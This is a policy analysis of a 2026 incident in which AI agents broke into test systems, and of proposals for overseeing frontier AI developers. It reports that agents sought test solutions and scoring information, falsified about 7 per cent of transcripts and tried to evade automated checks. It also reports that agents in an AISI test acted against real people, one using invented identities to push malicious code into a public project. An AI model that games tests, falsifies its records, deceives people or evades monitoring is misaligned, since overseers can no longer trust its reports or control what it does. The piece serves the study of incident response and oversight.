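$$1{,}300 \times 50 = 65{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

or more than 30 working years. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. METR couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

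The faked transcripts posed a similar difficulty. The team found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, in which an agent had falsified part of the record. All the falsifications were small and obvious tests, but a well-hidden one would be hard to find.

METR and OpenAI disagreed somewhat about the agents' purpose. OpenAI said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions, while METR concluded that most of them seemed to want information about how the test was scored. METR based this on an automated classification of 100 agents, which listed scoring information as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR said it hadn't had time to inspect the classification carefully and that the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's August report still called the search for solutions a primary driver, though it also described the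 agents' efforts to work out the scoring. The evidence leans slightly towards METR's reading.

### What they couldn't check

The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the agents would have behaved differently with other instructions, or done something worse. The agreed scope excluded the causes in training, OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, even though that attack set off the alarm of 19 July.

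METR eventually got two of the four kinds of access it had asked for: nearly complete transcripts and interviews with staff, nine of whom spoke with the team in some depth. It could not run the main model or search the training data. OpenAI's published account of the causes therefore rests on its own analysis, which found that rates of complex cheating and unauthorised communication had risen during a training run that contributed to the model.

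Soon after publication, some critics thought that three people and six days were far too little for an event of this size, and that OpenAI had excluded the most important questions. Others said that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it and decline to invite the investigators next time. They wanted something like the US system for transport accidents, in which a public board investigates with legal powers.

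METR answered some of this in the report. It said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It praised the company for sharing more data than it had first offered and called the exercise a strong precedent. It also admitted that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected its judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

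That admission is the best evidence for the critics. Still, the published report is unflattering to OpenAI, and many of the redactions concerned trade secrets such as how the main model had been trained. OpenAI also limited the direct quotations from agents' reasoning to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The limits on scope probably did more damage, because a reader can see where METR marked a redaction, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the investigators would have found in the weeks they weren't allowed to examine. The IAEA had a similar problem in March 2011, when it could publish only what Japan had confirmed.

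### AISI's own incident

On the morning of 28 July, the day before METR reached its agreement with OpenAI, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of their systems during a hacking test. Agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

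The AI Security Institute stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs, using software to scan the transcripts and experts to read them. Agents had taken 19 actions beyond the limits in ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no resulting harm and published its report about a week after the alert.

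OpenAI looks much slower than AISI, but the size of the gap depends on which alarm it is measured from. After the alarm of 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test runs in about five and a half hours, compared with one hour for AISI. After the alarm of 27 June, it let the test continue. AISI also had the advantage that OpenAI's announcement a week earlier had shown AISI's staff what such an alarm might mean.

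Holding its own logs clearly helped AISI, whose staff started reading them within minutes. After OpenAI made the link, METR waited nine days for an agreement and another 17 for a nearly complete set of transcripts, or 26 of the 37 days. But the scale of the event also explains part of METR's wait. OpenAI held its own logs too, yet its full technical report appeared no earlier than METR's. When METR asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI said it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct it. METR's set of transcripts was more than ten times the size of AISI's, and most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

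These figures support only a rough reading, but owning the logs seems to matter most for establishing the first facts, and size for the full explanation. OpenAI was able to name the models responsible a day after it made the link. If an agreement had already been in place, METR might have confirmed this within a few days but still needed most of August for the rest.

AISI's speed meant giving up some independence. It was investigating its own mistakes, which included giving agents open internet access and using a faulty task description in some runs. AISI disclosed both mistakes and said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but the two organisations were still settling the scope when AISI published.

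### Who must tell whom

Before July, some developers could already share warnings through a channel run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The channel covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities, according to *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides that the forum presented at a NIST workshop in May. A control incident doesn't fit these categories neatly, since the threat comes from the model itself. The forum takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments. A channel among developers probably wouldn't have reached Hugging Face, because the company mainly hosts other people's models.

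On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA (which had pooled companies' findings on Log4Shell) issued ten practices. They are voluntary, so a developer that reports an incident late or not at all breaks no rule.

The European Union and some American states impose binding duties. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. California's law on frontier AI has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

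| Arrangement | Who tells whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member developers tell one another, voluntarily | Continuously, with no stated deadline |
| Practices of October 2026 | Nobody is obliged to tell anyone | No binding deadline |
| EU AI Act and its code | Developers tell the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
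| California | Developers tell the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York | Large developers tell the state | 72 hours |

Some of these duties probably would not have covered the July attack. The EU's rules apply to models on the European market, and the main model was never released, so a duty to report would probably have depended on the small part that GPT-5.6 Sol played. California's law covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents often tried to evade automated checks but only rarely reasoned about evading people, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether this provision applied.

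In its slides, the forum warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The investigation supports this warning for causes and motives, which METR and OpenAI were still describing differently in late August, but not for the basic facts, which OpenAI published a day after making the link. The EU's code allows for this difference by calling for a short first report and fuller ones later.

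Even where the duties applied, they would not have made OpenAI report sooner in July. The deadlines run from the developer's discovery of the incident, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the link. A useful warning would have had to follow the alarms of 27 June or 5 July. The responders then thought a compromised internal server had harmed nobody outside the company, and none of these laws clearly requires a report of that.

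## Proposals for a standing network for frontier AI

A warning before the July attack would have required someone who saw the alarms of 27 June and 5 July, understood them and was free to tell people outside OpenAI. Since September the leading developers have begun to let outside researchers work inside their companies, which could allow such a person to see similar alarms. Other proposals would enlarge the US testing centre, hire research centres to check the government's judgements, or list experts who have agreed in advance to help when called. The designs differ mainly in who employs the experts and whether a developer can refuse them access.

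### A larger US centre, line by line

Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, the cybersecurity agency CISA still had no access to it. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites this as a sign that the government was unprepared. It estimates that the US centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

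The institute budgeted about $351,000 a year for each employee, which is the top salary on the ordinary federal scale ($195,200) multiplied by 1.8 to cover other costs. Its four main budget lines are almost exact multiples of this rate, so they were evidently calculated from headcounts. The lower rows of the table apply the institute's stated rates for everything else.

| Line | Cost ($ million) | Implied staff |
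|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
| *Subtotal* | *52.0* | *148* |
| Support staff, one for every 6 to 10 specialists | 5.2–8.7 | 15–25 |
| Other overheads, 10% of staff costs | 5.7–6.1 | |
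| Contracts and grants, 10% of all the above | 6.3–6.7 | |
| Computing, 8% of the same base | 5.0–5.3 | |
| *Total* | *74–79* | *163–173* |

The total falls a little short of $84 million. Reaching it would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four specialists. The gap matters less than the assumption, behind the largest budget item, that the centre can build its tests once and run them for many years before they need major updates. AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy range, and by the end of the year two models had solved it on every run they completed. So the $24.6 million is probably a permanent cost, and it may be too low.

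The same experience shows that a standing team would not sit idle between emergencies, contrary to one objection. Its staff would spend the quiet months replacing outdated tests.

A cheaper version, at $26 million, could run basic evaluations but would leave little time for industry or foreign partners. Before Mythos Preview appeared, the White House asked Congress for almost the same sum, $27 million for 2027. The institute puts the centre's present budget at $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year loan. It also says the administration could move other money without Congress, including from a $1.1 billion research account at NIST, about 70 per cent of which is flexible.

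An $84 million centre would have better monitoring, fuller records and staff with more practice, and its standards team might produce a common scale. Because it would need no new legal power, it would gain none over developers and could still examine their models only with their agreement. The White House could also still tell the centre not to publish, as it reportedly did in June.

### Evaluators inside the developers

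On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside an AI developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has gone further in putting this into practice. In October it gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic gives less trusted evaluators less access and independence. The biosafety non-profit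 SecureBio, for instance, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether tough tests provoke such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether OpenAI would notice it in the models' reasoning. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

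The newsletter writer thezvi welcomes these agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised. That seems right on the published terms, since a four-month project with a fixed list of questions is narrower than employee-like access. Still, the questions about internal use and detection are close to those OpenAI's on-call staff failed to ask in June.

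The hardest negotiations were over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's position with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

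The companies fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch would probably do more harm than good, because staff may hesitate to speak frankly in front of a colleague assigned to observe. Barring simultaneous work is reasonable, though it would use up the small supply of experts faster. Some trade secrets, such as the aspects of training that caused the July attack, are also evidence of risk, so no redaction rule can fully separate the two.

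Funding can also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, as Accenture does with Anthropic. Non-profits that bring their own funding avoid this conflict, but their donors can lose interest.

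Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

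Six people is also very few, as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with decades of examined process behind them. His objection is strongest against a claim to have audited a company, but six people who already know the tools and the staff could do a great deal in a first assessment of one new model.

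Embedding therefore provides access, experienced people and some ability to detect threats, but no common scale and no authority to judge. Because it can be set up without a law, a developer can end it.

### Examiners whom a developer cannot refuse

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would place federal examiners at the companies that develop the most advanced models, following the example of bank supervision and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would check the safeguards while the models were still in development. They would deal only with national security, not with business decisions or content moderation.

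The proposal would also fill the gap left by AISI's 73 per cent figure and the NSA's single secret threshold. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI, modelled on the biosafety levels that set the precautions a laboratory must take with a germ. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

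In principle, this design could supply all six parts. But the paper gives no budget, and its penalties for hiding known risks appear mainly in a section on military AI. It is also unsigned, so lawmakers can't tell from it who is prepared to defend its details.

*The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, imagines how a similar system would run. A resident team of 10 to 12 examiners studies each company, and separate specialists from a national laboratory test each new model without its safeguards on a government-controlled system. The company gives 45 days' notice before using the model internally, the testers have 30 days, and the company has seven days to answer a letter of findings. In the story, the system has just reached its twelfth company. At the Institute for Progress's rate per employee, resident teams at 12 companies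 would cost $42 million to $51 million a year, not including model testing.

Only a law could oblige companies to accept any of this. Members of Congress have proposed several.

- The FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent assessors and require each very large developer to retain one. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day in the July version, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
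- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make testing by the Energy Department compulsory and oblige developers to hand over code and the model files themselves on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

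Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its assessor from the licensed list and presumably pay it, so the assessor would have a reason to please the developer. Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework avoids this conflict of interest. A federal authority would manage the tests and fund itself from fees that companies pay for a charter to operate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The charter also comes with union seats on company boards and the separation of AI models from infrastructure, so the framework would be much harder to pass than its funding rule alone.

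None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need dozens of Republicans. States may act first. California has proposed independent monitors in AI laboratories and emergency shutdowns, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

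Compulsory access also makes political control more dangerous. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that in the eight weeks after Trump's June order, the government used an export order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks, both without published criteria. Officials with a right of access to every developer could also use it selectively. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary renamed the present centre and changed its mission. Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court, which would protect developers from an unfair ban but do little for the public if officials suppressed a worrying result. A duty to publish at least a one-line classification by a fixed date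 would help more in that case, without revealing secrets about methods.

### Research centres as outside assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that under Order 14409 the NSA both helps set the classified hacking test and applies it, so outside experts cannot catch mistakes.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, which are non-profit institutions on long-term government contracts, as outside assessors. She names MITRE's security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where CERT/CC began in 1988. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that receive a powerful model early. An electricity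 company that wants early access to protect itself currently can't find out how to qualify.

This design answers two objections well. The centres don't depend on money from developers, because their contracts restrict outside work. They also already have secure buildings and staff experienced in classified work, which matters because a new clearance often takes months. Liu accepts that adding an assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable, since the contracts already exist. The Defense Department would pay and could probably start without Congress.

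The centres are less independent of the government. The NSA belongs to the same department that would appoint and fund them, so a centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract. MITRE's funding for the CVE catalogue nearly lapsed in April 2025, which showed how exposed such a position can be. Outside review would probably catch honest errors in the tests, but it would protect less well against pressure from the government. It would also not make a developer hand over its model.

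Secrecy also makes the review harder to trust. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that the tests mostly give the government a head start on new hacking tools, which any government would want to keep private. De Mooy replies that export rules have long published the thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The NSA could do the same, although a public measure of hacking ability is much harder to define than a key length.

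### Registers, information-sharing and a hotline

A register of experts would not need a new law. It could follow the model of RANET, through which states offer the IAEA experts and equipment, and would record each specialist's field, clearances, employer, financial interests and notice period, along with the test environments their institution could lend. Home institutions would keep paying salaries, so a small office could run the register for a fraction of the cost of a new centre. The register could also save time. In July, METR and OpenAI took nine days to agree terms after OpenAI had made the link. Standard terms for secrecy, publication and access, signed in advance, could have removed most of that delay.

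The weak point is conflicts of interest, because the best-qualified people often work for developers or used to, as AISI's chief technology officer did. Excluding all of them would leave few experts. Asking them to judge their own employer would be worse, and asking them to judge a competitor would give them access to its secrets and a motive to be harsh. A workable rule might let employees of any developer explain how a technique works but leave the verdict to people without a current stake in any of the companies. Former employees could help judge a company once they had sold their shares in it. Even with such a rule, a register would supply experts but not access to developers. RANET teams travel only when a government asks for them, and AI experts would similarly need a developer's invitation.

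An information-sharing centre for AI would act at a later stage, learning of a dangerous model only after someone had used it. As the Institute for Progress describes it, banks, utilities and similar organisations would report attacks that used AI, and the centre would alert the others so they could repair the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security and the national cyber director's office would help to run it. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), CISA was still working to set up such a centre in November, and Congress is likely to ask about its progress.

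Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed sharing information with allies and opening a secure channel to China for serious AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The channel would need little more than the two governments' agreement, but an international body with its own inspectors would take much longer. The panel that reviewed the Ebola response estimated that a new international agency would take one to two years to set up, even for a threat on which governments already shared most of the science.

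### A report on a Friday

Suppose that on a Friday afternoon, staff at an American developer see an unreleased model break into well-defended test networks that its predecessor never got through, and the company's leaders know by six o'clock.

| Arrangement | Who could answer that evening | What they could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Today | The US centre and its taskforce, the NSA, AISI, any evaluators already embedded | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
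| $84 million centre | The same, with about 39 people for monitoring and testing | The same |
| Embedded evaluators | METR's six at Anthropic, or Apollo's team at OpenAI | Internal results and staff at once, within their contracts |
| Resident federal examiners | 10 to 12 people on site, then national laboratory testers | The model without its safeguards, by right |
| Research centres | Staff with clearances at existing secure sites, if the government calls them | The model, if the developer supplies it |
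| Expert register | Specialists without a disqualifying interest | Nothing until the developer lets them in |
| Information-sharing centre | Security teams at banks and utilities | Reports of attacks, of which there are none yet |

Today the developer decides whether to call anyone. If it does, testers could do much over the weekend. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, so testers who got access at six on Friday evening could run 12 attempts in parallel, for roughly $2,000, and have about half the results by nine on Saturday morning. AISI already has results for earlier models, so it could compare them with the new ones immediately. Explaining the results on Monday would be harder. The NSA could say whether the model crossed its secret threshold, and AISI could publish a percentage, but nobody could place the model on a scale that a hospital or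 a foreign government would recognise. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that under the present framework neither the administration nor the company would have to release the result, or even say that a review had taken place.

If the company says nothing, a larger centre, a research centre and a register would not know of the result until someone else told them. METR's researchers at Anthropic might well see it themselves, but they could not order any action. Their agreement lets them publish their own assessments, but it isn't public whether it would also let them alert the government that same night. Only resident examiners would both know of the result and have a duty to report it. Even they would need a faster process than the one in the fictional account, where testing alone can take 30 days, although the account also allows an emergency order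 for an imminent and severe danger.

The answer changes again if a Chinese company posts an open-weight model on Friday. Anyone could test it without asking permission, and embedded evaluators or American examiners would have no place inside the company. Speed would then depend on how many testers were ready and how current their tests were. The US centre took at least 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, and the extra staff in the $84 million estimate would make the most difference in this case.
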